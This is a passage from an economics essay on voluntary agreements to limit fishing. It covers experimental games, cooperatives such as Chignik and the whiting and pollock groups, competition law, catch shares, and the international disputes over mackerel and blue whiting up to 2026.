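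Selfish players would have voted for the efficient number in both cases. The results fit better with a model in which some people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they get less than others or more. These people can accept an agreement that treats everyone alike, but may block one that exempts some people. This is encouraging for fishing, where an agreement that includes everyone can require the same of each fisher. The results also suggest that a contract leaving eight of a hundred fishers free to profit from the restraint of the other 92 would be harder to get signed than the theory implies.

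How members set their obligations also seems to matter. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few people joined when an agreement required members to do whatever was best for the members as a group, as the theory predicts. Asking less of members didn't attract more of them, although it should have. Groups did much better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. Every member then had to give at least the same amount, which was never more than they had proposed themselves.

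Nosenzo and Tufano tested the right not to join separately from the right to leave. Two players had 20 tokens each. A token earned its owner 3 points if kept, or earned both players 2 points each if put into a joint account. If both kept everything, they earned 60 points each, and if both contributed everything, they earned 80 each, or £12. In one version, either player could decline to play at the start, and both would then get 61 points. In another, they played first and could cancel the result afterwards, in which case both also got 61.

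The right not to join had no effect on cooperation, but the right to cancel increased it. A player who gives everything to a partner who gives nothing has 40 points, and the partner has 100. If the first player cancels, both end up with 61. Players cancelled mainly to retaliate against free riders, and others seem to have contributed more because they expected this.

Cancelling works so well here because it leaves the free rider with nothing from the joint account. Fishers can do the same to a free rider only if ending the agreement actually ends everyone's restraint, as under a credible unanimity clause.

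McEvoy's agreements were in effect assurance contracts, because nobody paid if too few joined. They did not include Tabarrok's bonus, which helped in Cason and Zubrickas's experiments. A bonus should be especially useful in games like McEvoy's expensive version, since it would reward people for joining even when they expected others to refuse.

### Fishers and villagers

Most of the players in these experiments were students, who do not depend on a shared resource for their living, but some researchers have run the games with people who do. Cardenas ran versions with villagers in remote parts of Colombia, and the main results held up. Cardenas (2000) also found that a weakly enforced rule from outside left villagers poorer than they would have been without it and made their choices more selfish, apparently because the rule replaced their sense of obligation with a penalty too small to give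 them much reason to obey.

In *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources*, Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006) tested whether communication and outside regulation strengthen each other in fishing communities in three regions of Colombia. Groups of five played ten rounds without any rules, then ten more with communication, with one of two outside regulations (one enforced more strictly than the other), or with both communication and a regulation. The two strengthened each other in some regions and under some regulations, but there was no general pattern, so their combined effect has to be worked out for each community.

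In the laboratory, regulation does not always work as theory predicts either. *Comparing Regulations to Protect the Commons* (Ambec, Garapin et al., 2009) tested an access fee combined with a subsidy, tradable quotas, and non-tradable quotas. In theory, each would reduce use to the same level without hurting anyone. All three did reduce use by similar amounts, but none made every user better off. Some users would therefore have had reason to vote against these rules.

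The token games also leave out fishing itself. In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012) ran an experiment with recreational anglers at a private fishing pond. The anglers fished in groups, and a group earned more money when its members caught fewer fish, but they did not cooperate at all. Further treatments showed that the activity made the difference, rather than anglers being less cooperative than students or people behaving better in a laboratory than beside a pond. People who hold back in a token game may not do so when fishing, and recreational anglers give up some of their enjoyment when they catch less. People who fish for a living give up income, so neither the students nor the anglers are a close substitute for a working crew.

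## Fishers' associations and cooperatives within one country

Fishers have made many arrangements of their own. What each case proves depends on whom the arrangement bound, who enforced it, and whether it could exclude outsiders.

### Alanya's fishing sites and Maine's lobster territories

In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers worked the inshore waters of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, mostly in boats with crews of two or three. They fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes how the local cooperative worked out a remedy over about ten years of trial and error. Each September, the fishers list every licensed fisher in the town and all the usable sites, which are spaced so that nets at one site don't block fish from reaching the next. They then draw lots for the sites. Each boat moves one site east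 every day until January, then one site west every day until May, so everyone gets a turn at the best places.

The rotation binds every licensed fisher in Alanya, including those who never joined the cooperative, so it is voluntary only in the broadest sense. The fishers enforce it themselves with almost no extra effort. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there at dawn and notice an intruder, and the others will back that fisher because they want the same support when they have a good site.

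But the rotation settles only who fishes where. It doesn't limit the total catch or the number of licensed fishers. In the 12 − E model, twelve boats that took turns perfectly would still earn nothing. Alanya's fishers ended the fighting and the waste of racing for sites, but they did not solve the problem that Gordon described. Ostrom rated the arrangement as fragile.

Maine's lobster fishers limit entry. The anthropologist James Acheson found in the 1970s and 1980s that a newcomer needed both a state licence and the acceptance of a particular harbour's fishers, who treated the nearby waters as theirs. If someone set traps in another harbour's territory, the locals might first tie a knot in a buoy line as a warning. If the traps stayed, the locals cut them loose.

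Cutting traps is illegal, and it enforces boundaries on people who never agreed to them, so it is not a contract. It does seem to work, though. Acheson compared harbours where fishers defended the whole boundary with harbours where they defended only the waters close to home. Where they defended the whole boundary, there were fewer boats, the lobsters were larger and the fishers earned more. Rich grounds are more worth defending, which may explain part of the difference. State law also protected small lobsters and egg-bearing females, so the territories were not the only restraint.

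### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. The long-lived ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
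4. The monitors are users or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. The government does not challenge the users' right to organize.
8. In large systems, local groups work within larger ones.

The list fits much of the theory. Clear boundaries prevent newcomers from taking the rent that restraint creates, and good monitoring shortens the time in which a cheat can profit. Mild first penalties are harder to explain with the simplest folk theorem, but they match how players in the laboratory treated cheats.

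Ostrom also studied failures, including several fisheries. In Mawelle, a village in Sri Lanka, fishers hauled large nets onto the beach and took turns at the best times and places, much as in Alanya. Nothing effective stopped people from adding nets. By the early 1970s there were about a hundred, though a fraction of that number could have caught the same amount of fish. Most of the fishery's rent had disappeared, although the rotation still shared what remained fairly.

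At Bodrum, also in Turkey, the local fishers did well until larger trawlers arrived, followed by part-time fishers and charter boats serving tourists. The groups had no forum for agreeing on rules. The Bay of Izmir had even more fishers, with different gear and competing interests, and they made no effective rules. In all three places, the users could not keep others out.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) tested Ostrom's principles against 91 studies of community resource management. They found good support for the principles and split three of them in two to make them more precise. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011) found that strong local leadership was the best predictor of success in 130 fisheries that users and governments managed together. Leadership is not one of Ostrom's principles, but it fits the theory of participation, because someone has to do the work of organizing for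 a small share of the gain.

### Unequal skill and disputed oil

Fishers in the 12 − E model are identical, so equal shares are an obvious way to divide the gains. Johnson and Libecap (1982), in *Contracting Problems and Regulation*, argued that differences in skill are a main reason real fishers fail to agree. If all fishers were equally skilled, each would gain from a limit and they would adopt one quickly. When skill varies, the best fishers lose the most under a uniform quota, so they oppose it.

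Suppose ten fishers share a catch worth 100. Two skilled ones land 25 each and the other eight land 6.25 each. Each boat costs 5 to run, so the skilled fishers earn 20 each and the others 1.25. The two best boats could take the whole catch for a profit of 90. Splitting this profit equally would give everyone 9, and the skilled fishers, who already earn 20, would refuse. Splitting it in proportion to past catches would give them 22.5 each and the others about 5.6, so everyone would gain.

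Unequal skill therefore rules out only the simplest agreement, but it leaves a surplus of 40 with no obvious way to divide it. The less skilled fishers can reasonably ask for more than 5.6. Past catches are a poor guide if a fisher has just bought a better boat or had a bad year, and each side can exaggerate what it would earn without a deal.

Oil companies face a similar problem. Oil moves underground, so firms with leases above the same reservoir race to pump it out. They can instead agree to "unitize" the field, meaning that one firm runs it and all of them share the profits. This saves the cost of unneeded wells and can raise total production to between two and five times what racing produces. The firms are few, sophisticated and used to signing contracts.

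Even so, they often fail. Libecap and Wiggins reported that in 1975, units covering a whole reservoir produced only 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's. In *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) blamed imperfect information about what each lease was worth. The firms could all see how many wells a lease had and how much it had produced, but each had its own estimate of the oil still underground. The seven negotiations in the paper took four to nine years to reach agreement, and five produced units smaller than the area first discussed.

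Policies on federal land were more successful because they encouraged firms to sign unit agreements during exploration, before anyone knew who had the best lease. The theory of private information suggests this remedy. But the cases do not isolate the effect of information, because the firms also had unequal leases and reasons to hold out for a larger share. The failures were also less severe than the large-group theorems might suggest, since many fields eventually formed units.

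*Contracting and the Commons* finds that Libecap and Ostrom reached similar conclusions from very different cases. Both saw three factors as decisive: the make-up of the group, the information its members have, and whether shares are in proportion to contributions.

### The Chignik salmon cooperative

Around a hundred people hold permits to catch sockeye salmon at Chignik, a remote fishery in south-western Alaska. The state issues the permits, and its managers open and close the fishery to let enough salmon reach their spawning lakes. Permit holders still raced each other to catch the rest. Between 1990 and 2001, the average engine on a Chignik boat grew from 392 to 500 horsepower.

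When competition from farmed salmon helped drive down prices in the 1990s, the permit holders discussed fishing together. They knew this could work because a few boats had fished for the whole fleet during price strikes and caught large amounts. According to Knapp's *The Chignik Salmon Cooperative*, they first wanted a purely private contract but could not agree on how to share the profits. The most successful fishers wanted shares based on past catches, while others wanted equal shares. In 2001, the nine highest earners averaged $227,000 in gross earnings and the lowest 42 averaged $50,000.

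To get around the dispute, the director of their association proposed that anyone could join a cooperative that paid equal shares, and the rest could go on competing. The state would give each group its own part of the catch and its own fishing times. In January 2002, the Alaska Board of Fisheries adopted the plan, giving the cooperative 0.9% of the catch for each member, or a full proportional share if at least 85 joined.

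| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 77 | 77 | 87 | 76 |
| Independents | 22 | 24 | 13 | 23 |
| Share of catch per member | 0.90% | 0.90% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
| Average share per independent | 1.40% | 1.28% | 1.00% | 1.37% |

This division removed the main threat in the stability models, an outsider who fishes more when others hold back. At Chignik, independents could race only against each other, and any fish the cooperative left for later remained reserved for it. Independents got more per person because the Board assumed they had been the better fishers. The extra share gave them a reason to accept the division, although nobody asked for their formal consent.

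In its first year, the cooperative hired 18 of its members to fish and paid those who worked the whole season $47,000 each, on top of their share of the profits. It used about 16 boats to land daily catches that had taken 46 boats in the late 1990s. The crews no longer had to chase every fish and could wait until low tide concentrated the salmon in a channel, then take several thousand in one haul. They also handled the fish more gently and kept some alive until the processing plant was ready. Kitts and Edwards (2003), in *Cooperatives in US fisheries*, report that the best fish earned a premium of 8 cents a pound on a base price of 63 cents.

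Each member received a dividend of about $28,000 in 2002 and again in 2003, and $15,000 in 2004, when the run was smaller.

Deacon, Parker and Costello (2010), in *Overcoming the common pool problem through voluntary cooperation*, estimate that the Chignik salmon cooperative increased the fishery's rent by at least 25%. They used data from Chignik and nearby fisheries from before, during and after the cooperative. Because the policy started and then stopped, some other trend is less likely to explain the change. The gains came from using fewer boats and more skilled crews, and from deciding together when and where to fish, sharing information about where the salmon were, and sharing equipment. Deacon and colleagues found no sign of such coordination among the independent fishers.

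Estimates of the savings depend heavily on how many boats would have fished without the cooperative. Knapp assumes 85 for 2002. Only 41 fished, which on that assumption saved about $1.2 million in fuel, insurance and maintenance, or 26% of the value of the catch. But in 2006, after the cooperative had closed, just 48 permit holders fished. If 48 is used for 2002 instead of 85, the savings fall to about 4% of the value of the catch. However, 48 is probably too low for this comparison, because many boats needed expensive repairs after four years in harbour.

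Knapp also estimates that 130 to 150 crew jobs disappeared. Whether the crews' lost pay counts as a saving depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Local people disagreed about whether the lost jobs mattered much to the villages.

### Who lost at Chignik, and how the cooperative ended

The plan let people who disliked equal shares keep fishing for themselves. Deacon and colleagues show that such a reform can leave every fisher better off if the catch is suitably divided. The result is still not fully efficient, since some skilled fishers will choose to keep racing for fish.

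It is not clear that everyone at Chignik gained. A state analysis after the first season found that independents had averaged no more than 1.40% of the catch each in earlier years. But their average share fell to 1.00% in 2004, when more people joined the cooperative. Shorter openings also made fishing riskier, because a boat with engine failure could now lose much more of its season. In a survey of 88 permit holders after 2002, 70% felt positive about the change and 15% felt very negative. The independents who answered generally said it had made them worse off.

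Members who would not have fished anyway gained the most. Knapp estimates that about 15 of them received dividends totaling $420,000 in 2002. Supporters saw the payments as a return on years of investment in boats and permits. One opponent called them "something of a welfare program".

Michael Grunert, a high-earning fisher who had stayed out of the cooperative, sued, and another permit holder joined him. A lower court upheld it in 2002. In March 2005, a majority of the Alaska Supreme Court struck down the rule behind it in *Grunert v. State*. State law required permit holders to fish for themselves, but the cooperative allowed "people who are not actually fishing to benefit from the fishery resource". An efficient agreement often has to allow this, since it must pay someone to stay ashore.

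The Board then required each member to make at least ten deliveries a season. The court let the cooperative operate for a fourth season but rejected this version too. As the Alaska Supreme Court explained in *State v. Grunert* (2006), members could still profit from deliveries that others had made. The judges added that the legislature could authorize cooperatives. It had not done so by the time Knapp wrote.

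Chignik is therefore evidence that a large group can manage a fishery jointly while some people stay out. But the members' contract could work only because the state limited permits, protected the stock and kept the two fleets apart. A private contract without this help had already failed. The lawsuit ended the cooperative because the Board lacked the authority to create it, so the ending is little evidence of whether the members could have kept it going.

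### The whiting and pollock cooperatives

In 1997, four companies with ships that catch and process fish at sea privately agreed to divide their shared quota in the Pacific whiting fishery. Regulators had set a total catch for the companies as a group and closed the group to newcomers, but the companies had still raced each other for the fish. The contract gave each company a fixed share, and companies with less efficient ships could lease their shares to others.

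According to Kitts and Edwards, the companies had no need to hurry, so they got 40% more surimi, a fish paste, from each tonne of whiting. They also made more fillets, which were worth more, and timed their fishing for when the roe was ripe.

The contract bound only the companies that signed it, which makes it closer than Chignik to the contracts in the theory. All four companies signed, and four is few enough for a unanimity clause to be credible in the 12 − E model. The model fits only loosely, since it has no fixed quota. But a company that refused to sign could have kept racing for the whole quota, leaving the others little reason to keep to their shares.

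Companies fishing for pollock in the Bering Sea wanted the same arrangement, but regulators had not defined the groups or their quotas clearly enough. The companies went to Congress, which passed the American Fisheries Act in 1998. The act divided most of the catch between ships that process their own fish, boats that deliver to processing ships and boats that deliver to plants on shore. Cooperatives began to form the following year. As at Chignik, the members agreed among themselves only after the government had decided how much they could catch and who else could fish.

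Some fishers coordinate without an official quota. The anthropologist Bonnie McCay described a New Jersey cooperative that tried to limit its members' whiting catches. Kitts and Edwards think such groups depend on unusual features of their local fishery. A typical cooperative can do little about overfishing without limits on entry and catch. Of the 102 fishery cooperatives in the United States in 1980, 70 were active, and these mostly bought supplies and sold fish.

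### When competition law forbids an agreement

An agreement among fishers to catch less fish is also an agreement among competitors to sell less. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 can make that a crime. Congress gave fishers a partial exemption in 1934, when it allowed them to form associations to catch and market fish together. These associations may not raise prices unduly or force others to follow their terms.

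The best-known prosecution involved nearly all the commercial shrimp and oyster fishers in Mississippi's coastal ports. Their association set minimum prices, and members who sold for less faced fines, suspension and the loss of the money they had made. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association v. United States* (1956), its members also boycotted packers who bought from outsiders and pressed other fishers to join. In July 1951, several hundred members picketed the docks at Pascagoula and forcibly kept out-of-state fishers from selling their shrimp.

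The court upheld the convictions, holding that the association had gone beyond any exemption by shutting out everyone who did not trade at its prices. The opinion describes no limit on catches, so the case is weak evidence that judges destroyed a conservation agreement. It is more useful as an example of how an association might solve the outsider problem. The shrimpers used threats and force, and few people would call the result voluntary for the fishers they drove away.

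The Maine Lobstermen's Association and its president faced a similar charge in 1957, when an indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine accused them of fixing a minimum price for live lobsters.

In other cases, the law may have prevented useful restraint. Adler (2004), in *Conservation Through Collusion*, argues that prosecutors pursued fishing unions and cooperatives even where their agreements helped conserve fish. Monterey Sardine Industries in California, for example, lost an antitrust case in 1941. The Cato Institute's *Conservation cartels* notes that sardine catches later fell from over 500,000 tons a year to under 20,000, and suggests that the association might have prevented the collapse. But it accepts that changes in the ocean might have caused the collapse anyway, so nobody can know whether the agreement would have worked.

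Yandle (1998) warned that oyster and shrimp fishers who meet to limit their catch risk breaking federal and state law. In the 12 − E model, eleven fishers acting separately land fish worth 99, but only 84 under the agreement that earns them the most, so a competition authority would be right that the agreement reduces output. Buyers lose nothing if plenty of other fish is on sale, but they might if the fishers supplied most of the market. Where the stock is so depleted that fewer boats would soon catch more, the agreement helps buyers too.

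Courts typically treat agreements to divide output as illegal in themselves, as Sullivan notes in *Harvesting Cooperatives and U.S. Antitrust Law*. The whiting and pollock cooperatives avoided this problem because the government had already fixed the total catch. The Department of Justice (2000) told Sullivan, the lawyer for twelve pollock boats, that it did not intend to challenge their plan to divide a quota, because dividing it would not reduce the amount of fish on sale and might even increase it by ending a wasteful race for fish.

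American fishers thus face far less legal risk when they divide up a limit set by the government than when they set one themselves. This is partly why some voluntary solutions are rare in the United States, so their rarity is not evidence that fishers could not have made them work. But legal risk cannot explain most of the failures. The 1934 exemption covers "collectively catching" fish, and many cooperatives that could have used it were in open-access fisheries, where newcomers would have taken whatever the members left.

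### Catch shares

Catch shares are now the most common way to end the race to fish. Each share gives its owner the right to a fixed fraction of the total permitted catch, so nobody gains by getting to the fish first. Owners who can fish cheaply buy or lease shares from those who can't.

There is strong evidence that tradable catch shares raise profits. Liese and Crosson (2023), in *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management*, list Alaskan halibut, West Coast groundfish and Gulf of Mexico red snapper among the American fisheries that became more profitable after adopting them. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found that the shares slowed the race to fish. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) studied more than 11,000 fisheries worldwide and found that those with catch shares were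 about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. Governments don't choose fisheries for catch shares at random, so some of that difference may reflect which fisheries they chose.

Catch shares leave some possible gains unrealized because they fix how much each owner may catch, but not where or when. Owners can still compete for the most convenient or valuable part of the stock, whereas the Chignik cooperative sent its boats wherever the group would earn the most.

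Catch shares also leave some fishers worse off. Shuman reports in *How Fishermen Lost the Right to Fish* that catch shares in the Gulf of Mexico are concentrating the red snapper fishery in fewer hands and driving out people who fish from their own boats. Much of the efficiency gain comes from having fewer boats, so the disagreement is mainly about who gets the rent. If a government gives the shares away, the first owners receive the rent, and later entrants have to buy or lease shares.

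As Sinden points out about tradable quotas, only the trading is voluntary. The state decides who receives the first shares and punishes people who fish without one. Some programmes are arguably voluntary in the broadest sense, because American law requires a referendum of permit holders before new individual quotas can begin in the Gulf of Mexico or New England. But a fisher who votes against the quotas is still bound by them if enough others vote in favour. No catch-share programme of this kind satisfies voluntary participation, because nobody can stay out and keep fishing as before.

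That may be why governments find the programmes hard to introduce. Deacon and colleagues report that such rights covered less than 2% of the world's fisheries when they wrote, and suggest that people who do well under the existing rules block the change. Ostrom's work suggests that users could settle more of these losses privately. Libecap asks why they have not, and also points to conflicting interests.

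### Arrangements that nobody studied

Researchers can interview the members of an arrangement that has lasted fifty years, but they rarely hear about one that fell apart after two meetings. If a thousand villages tried to limit their fishing and fifty succeeded, someone who visited only those fifty would learn that success is possible, and perhaps how those villages managed it, but not that 95% of attempts had failed.

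The same problem affects the design principles. Finding monitors in every lasting arrangement does not show that monitoring helped them last, because most of the failed arrangements may have had monitors too. Ostrom's failed cases help with this, as do the later reviews, but most of those reviews draw on published case studies and so reflect the choices of the people who wrote those studies.

The oil field data avoid much of this problem because the figures for Oklahoma and Texas include oil from fields without agreements. Comparable figures for fishers' own agreements are hard to find. The failed private contract at Chignik is on record mainly because a successful cooperative followed it.

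Selection can also make voluntary arrangements look weaker than they are. Some groups never tried one because their lawyers warned them about competition law, and others had no reason to try because the state had already limited the catch. Researchers are also drawn to famous collapses and may overlook harbours where people have quietly kept to an agreement.

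## Agreements between fishing states

No court or police force can make a state join a fishing agreement or keep to one. Fish stocks that cross borders therefore provide the closest real test of the theorems about outsiders. The states involved are few, employ scientists and lawyers, and can renegotiate every year.

### Coastal zones and the high seas

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shores. Boats from any country may fish on the high seas beyond that limit. Under a 1995 UN agreement, states that share a straddling stock should manage it through a regional fisheries organization. Any state with an interest in the fishery may join if it accepts the organization's rules. But Toumasatos and Steinshamn (2017) explain in *Coalition formation with externalities* that these organizations lack the power to keep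 non-members from fishing or to set the terms on which newcomers join.

In the north-east Atlantic, the organization is the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC). It manages only the high seas. The coastal states divide the rest among themselves, and for mackerel that is most of the fishery. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an independent scientific body, estimates in its yearly catch advice, *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), that fleets took only 14% of the 2024 catch in NEAFC's waters.

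A shared stock is not quite open access, because each state can close its own waters to foreign boats. But it cannot stop the fish from swimming into a neighbour's waters. If the fish hardly move, the neighbours may not need an agreement. Toumasatos and Steinshamn give the example of the Georges Bank scallops, which Canada and the United States share.

### How the mackerel dispute began

Until the late 2000s, the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands managed mackerel together, and Russia got a share through NEAFC. (The EU negotiates as one party, so it counts as one state here.) Then the fish began to spread north and west, perhaps because the sea was warmer or because the stock had grown. Iceland had earlier asked to be recognised as a coastal state for mackerel, but the others had refused. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes, or 18% of the total catch, in 2008.

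The Faroese saw how much Iceland was catching, decided that their own quota was too low, and left the agreement in 2009. Their catch rose from 14,000 tonnes that year to 122,000 in 2011. The EU and Norway made a deal without them in 2010, and the Faroes rejoined them in a five-year arrangement in 2014. Iceland, Greenland and Russia remained outside and caught 368,000 tonnes that year. The three members alone took about 1.03 million tonnes, slightly more than ICES had advised for all states together.

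| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Sum of quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 545 | 532 | 661 | 21% |
| 2008 | 456 | 458 | 635 | 39% |
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 | 53% |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 31% |

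These figures are from ICES, and the advised catch is the top of the range in years when ICES gave one. Catches exceeded the advice by an average of 15% from 2000 to 2007, and have exceeded it by an average of 39% since 2010. The old agreement was therefore worth having, although its members did not keep to the advice either. Even full compliance would not have ended overfishing in the economist's sense, because ICES aims for the largest sustainable catch rather than the largest profit.

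Since 2010, the total mackerel catch has never exceeded the sum of the declared quotas by more than about 4%. Judging by these totals, states overfish mostly by declaring quotas that add up to too much, not by secretly exceeding them. Mackerel is therefore a better test of the theorems about joining agreements than of the theory of cheating in repeated games.

Britain's departure from the EU turned one negotiating party into two. Norway's catch rose from 212,000 tonnes in 2020 to 294,000 in 2022, and the Faroese catch from 69,000 in 2020 to 176,000 in 2023. In June 2024, Norway, the Faroes and the UK agreed on quotas, as IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) reported. The Faroese catch then fell back to 72,000 tonnes.

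### The four-party deal of December 2025

In September 2025, ICES estimated the spawning stock of mackerel at 2.74 million tonnes. This is below the danger level of 3.07 million, the smallest stock known to have bred well. ICES advised cutting the catch by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes in 2026, which would give the stock an even chance of being back above the danger level in 2027.

On 15 December, the UK, Norway, the Faroes and Iceland agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the advice. ICES had listed this figure among its alternatives and put the chance of recovery by 2027 at 43%. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets out how the four divided the limit:

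| | Share before transfers | Share after transfers | Share of the 2024 catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 25.36% | 30.55% | 25.1% |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 27.9% |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 8.0% |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 10.0% |
| All four | 79.45% | 79.45% | 71.0% |

The transfers are side payments made in fish. The other three gave the UK 5.19% of the limit in a package that also covered access to one another's waters. According to the trade site FiskerForum, Norway kept the right to catch much of its mackerel in British waters.

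The deal left 20.55% for the EU, Greenland and Russia, whose fleets had taken 29% of the catch in 2024. The four states' quotas came to about 238,000 tonnes, more than ICES had advised for all countries combined. The trade magazine World Fishing reported that the EU fishing industry complained the deal shut it out and entrenched overfishing. The EU set a provisional quota for the first half of 2026 in line with the scientific advice, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025).

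The four governments could reply that having no deal would have been worse. World Fishing reported that they expected the arrangement to reduce fishing pressure by a further 9%. But Russia set itself a quota of 22.5% of the limit. Added to the four states' 79.45%, this brought the total to about 102% of the limit, without counting any catch by the EU or Greenland.

In September 2026, ICES doubled its advised mackerel catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027 and put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, said the improvement vindicated the higher limit for 2026 (Strong 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). ICES's forecasts give this claim little support. A year earlier, ICES had expected the choice between catch limits of 174,357 and 299,010 tonnes to change the 2026 spawning stock by only about 21,000 tonnes.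 The new estimate is almost 470,000 tonnes above the forecast, so nearly all of the difference must have come from something else, such as more young fish or a revised assessment.

The doubled advice also does not mean that fleets can catch more. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same figure as a cut of 11%. If that comparison is with the expected catch in 2026, the fleets were on course to take about 397,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised for that year. The six coastal states still had no common agreement, and *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) notes that their combined catches are generally well above the advice.

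### Which mackerel coalitions should have held?

Several economists have modelled the dispute with the same kind of stability test as in the 12 − E model, but with unequal states and a stock that grows. Toumasatos and Steinshamn review the earlier work. Ellefsen found that a full agreement between the EU, Norway and the Faroes could be stable with a suitable division of the profit, but that once Iceland had entered the fishery, no division would keep all four in the agreement. Jensen and colleagues concluded that each state did best by not cooperating, whatever the others did. In Hannesson's models, the bargaining strength of Iceland and the Faroes depends on why the fish migrate. If mackerel reach their waters only when the stock is large, the two have little bargaining power, because overfishing would drive the fish away from them first. They have much more if the fish come regardless of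 the size of the stock.

Toumasatos and Steinshamn modelled how Brexit would affect the existing fishing arrangement, which Iceland had not joined. The arrangement was stable in all eight versions of their model when the UK was part of the EU, but in only one case when the UK was a separate fifth player. The first result is weak evidence because they already knew who had signed. The second was a forecast, and deals without the EU did later replace the arrangement. But the five-player results were sensitive to assumptions about how the stock grows and how fishing costs depend on it, and the model left out Greenland and Russia.

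In the 12 − E model, splitting one state into two makes agreement harder because any state that leaves a full agreement can earn 16 if the rest carry on, however small its share was. An extra state therefore adds 16 to the total needed to keep every state in the agreement, while the fishery still yields only 36.

Differences in cost can offset this. In the randomly drawn cases of Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues, cost differences usually did with three states but hardly ever with six. Mackerel fits this pattern well. Three parties had an agreement, but six coastal states have been unable to make one. But the fish also moved while the number of parties grew, so the case does not show how much each change contributed to the failure to agree.

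### Blue whiting, where a model and the states disagreed

Blue whiting is a small relative of cod that crosses the same waters. In the early 2000s, the coastal states claimed shares that added up to almost 180% of any total catch they could have set. Each state also let its fleet catch as much as it liked in its own waters and on the high seas. The catch in 2001 was almost three times what ICES had recommended, and by 2004 it had reached 2.4 million tonnes.

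On 16 December 2005, after six years of talks, the EU, the Faroes, Norway and Iceland agreed on a limit of 2 million tonnes. The EU received 30.5%, the Faroes 26.125%, Norway 25.745% and Iceland 17.63%. Russia, which the others did not accept as a coastal state, got transfers from some of them and an allowance on the high seas. Fishermen's organizations from the EU, Iceland and Norway had signed a similar agreement that summer.

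Ekerhovd (2008), in *The Blue Whiting Coalition Game*, tested this four-state coalition in a model with ten age groups of fish and fleets that follow the stock through the year. The result depends on whether the remaining members keep cooperating after one leaves. If they do, at least one state gains by leaving, and Ekerhovd concludes that a coastal-state agreement is unlikely. If a departure dissolves the coalition, the full agreement is stable and fishing separately is unstable.

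The states had already made the agreement that the first version calls unlikely, and they renewed it for 2007 and 2008. One explanation is that each of them expected a departure to end the deal for everyone. The mackerel dispute gives some reason to doubt this, because after the Faroes left the mackerel agreement in 2009, the EU and Norway went without a deal for a while but then made a new one between themselves. Another explanation is that the blue whiting limit was loose at first, so the states had less to gain by leaving. The 2006 limit was only about a sixth below the 2004 catch.

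The 2025 mackerel deal has a clause that resembles Ekerhovd's second rule. The deal runs through 2028 and continues after that unless one party gives the others twelve months' notice of withdrawal. As worded, a single notice is enough to release all four parties. But the text doesn't stop the other three from signing a new deal the next day, so the clause has the same weakness as any unanimity clause.

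### Norway and Russia in the Barents Sea

According to the theory, agreements are most likely to succeed when only two states share a stock, because a state that leaves can't benefit from others continuing to limit their catches. Norway and Russia share the cod and haddock of the Barents Sea. In October 2026, they agreed on quotas for 2027 during a continuing conflict over access to fishing grounds and ports, as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*.

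Four months earlier, Norway had joined the rest of NEAFC in voting to restrict Russian mackerel fishing. Norway and Russia thus agreed on the stock that only they share, but were on opposite sides over mackerel, which they share with five others. Goodwill can hardly explain the difference. However, an agreed quota is not necessarily efficient, and the two states were raising theirs.

### Ports, fuel and supermarkets

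The measures against Russia are the clearest recent attempt to make staying out of an agreement less profitable. Russia had set its own mackerel quota for 2026 at 67,548 tonnes. In June, every other NEAFC member backed a cap of 1,495 tonnes on Russian catches in international waters, about 0.5% of the four-party limit. Members' vessels may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the limit. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) gives these details. The measures took effect on 28 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

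Such measures could work in principle. Suppose they add a cost t to each of an outsider's boats in the 12 − E model. A state that leaves a full agreement then earns ((12 − 2t)/3)², and staying earns it 36/n. Leaving no longer pays if

t ≥ 6 − 9/√n.

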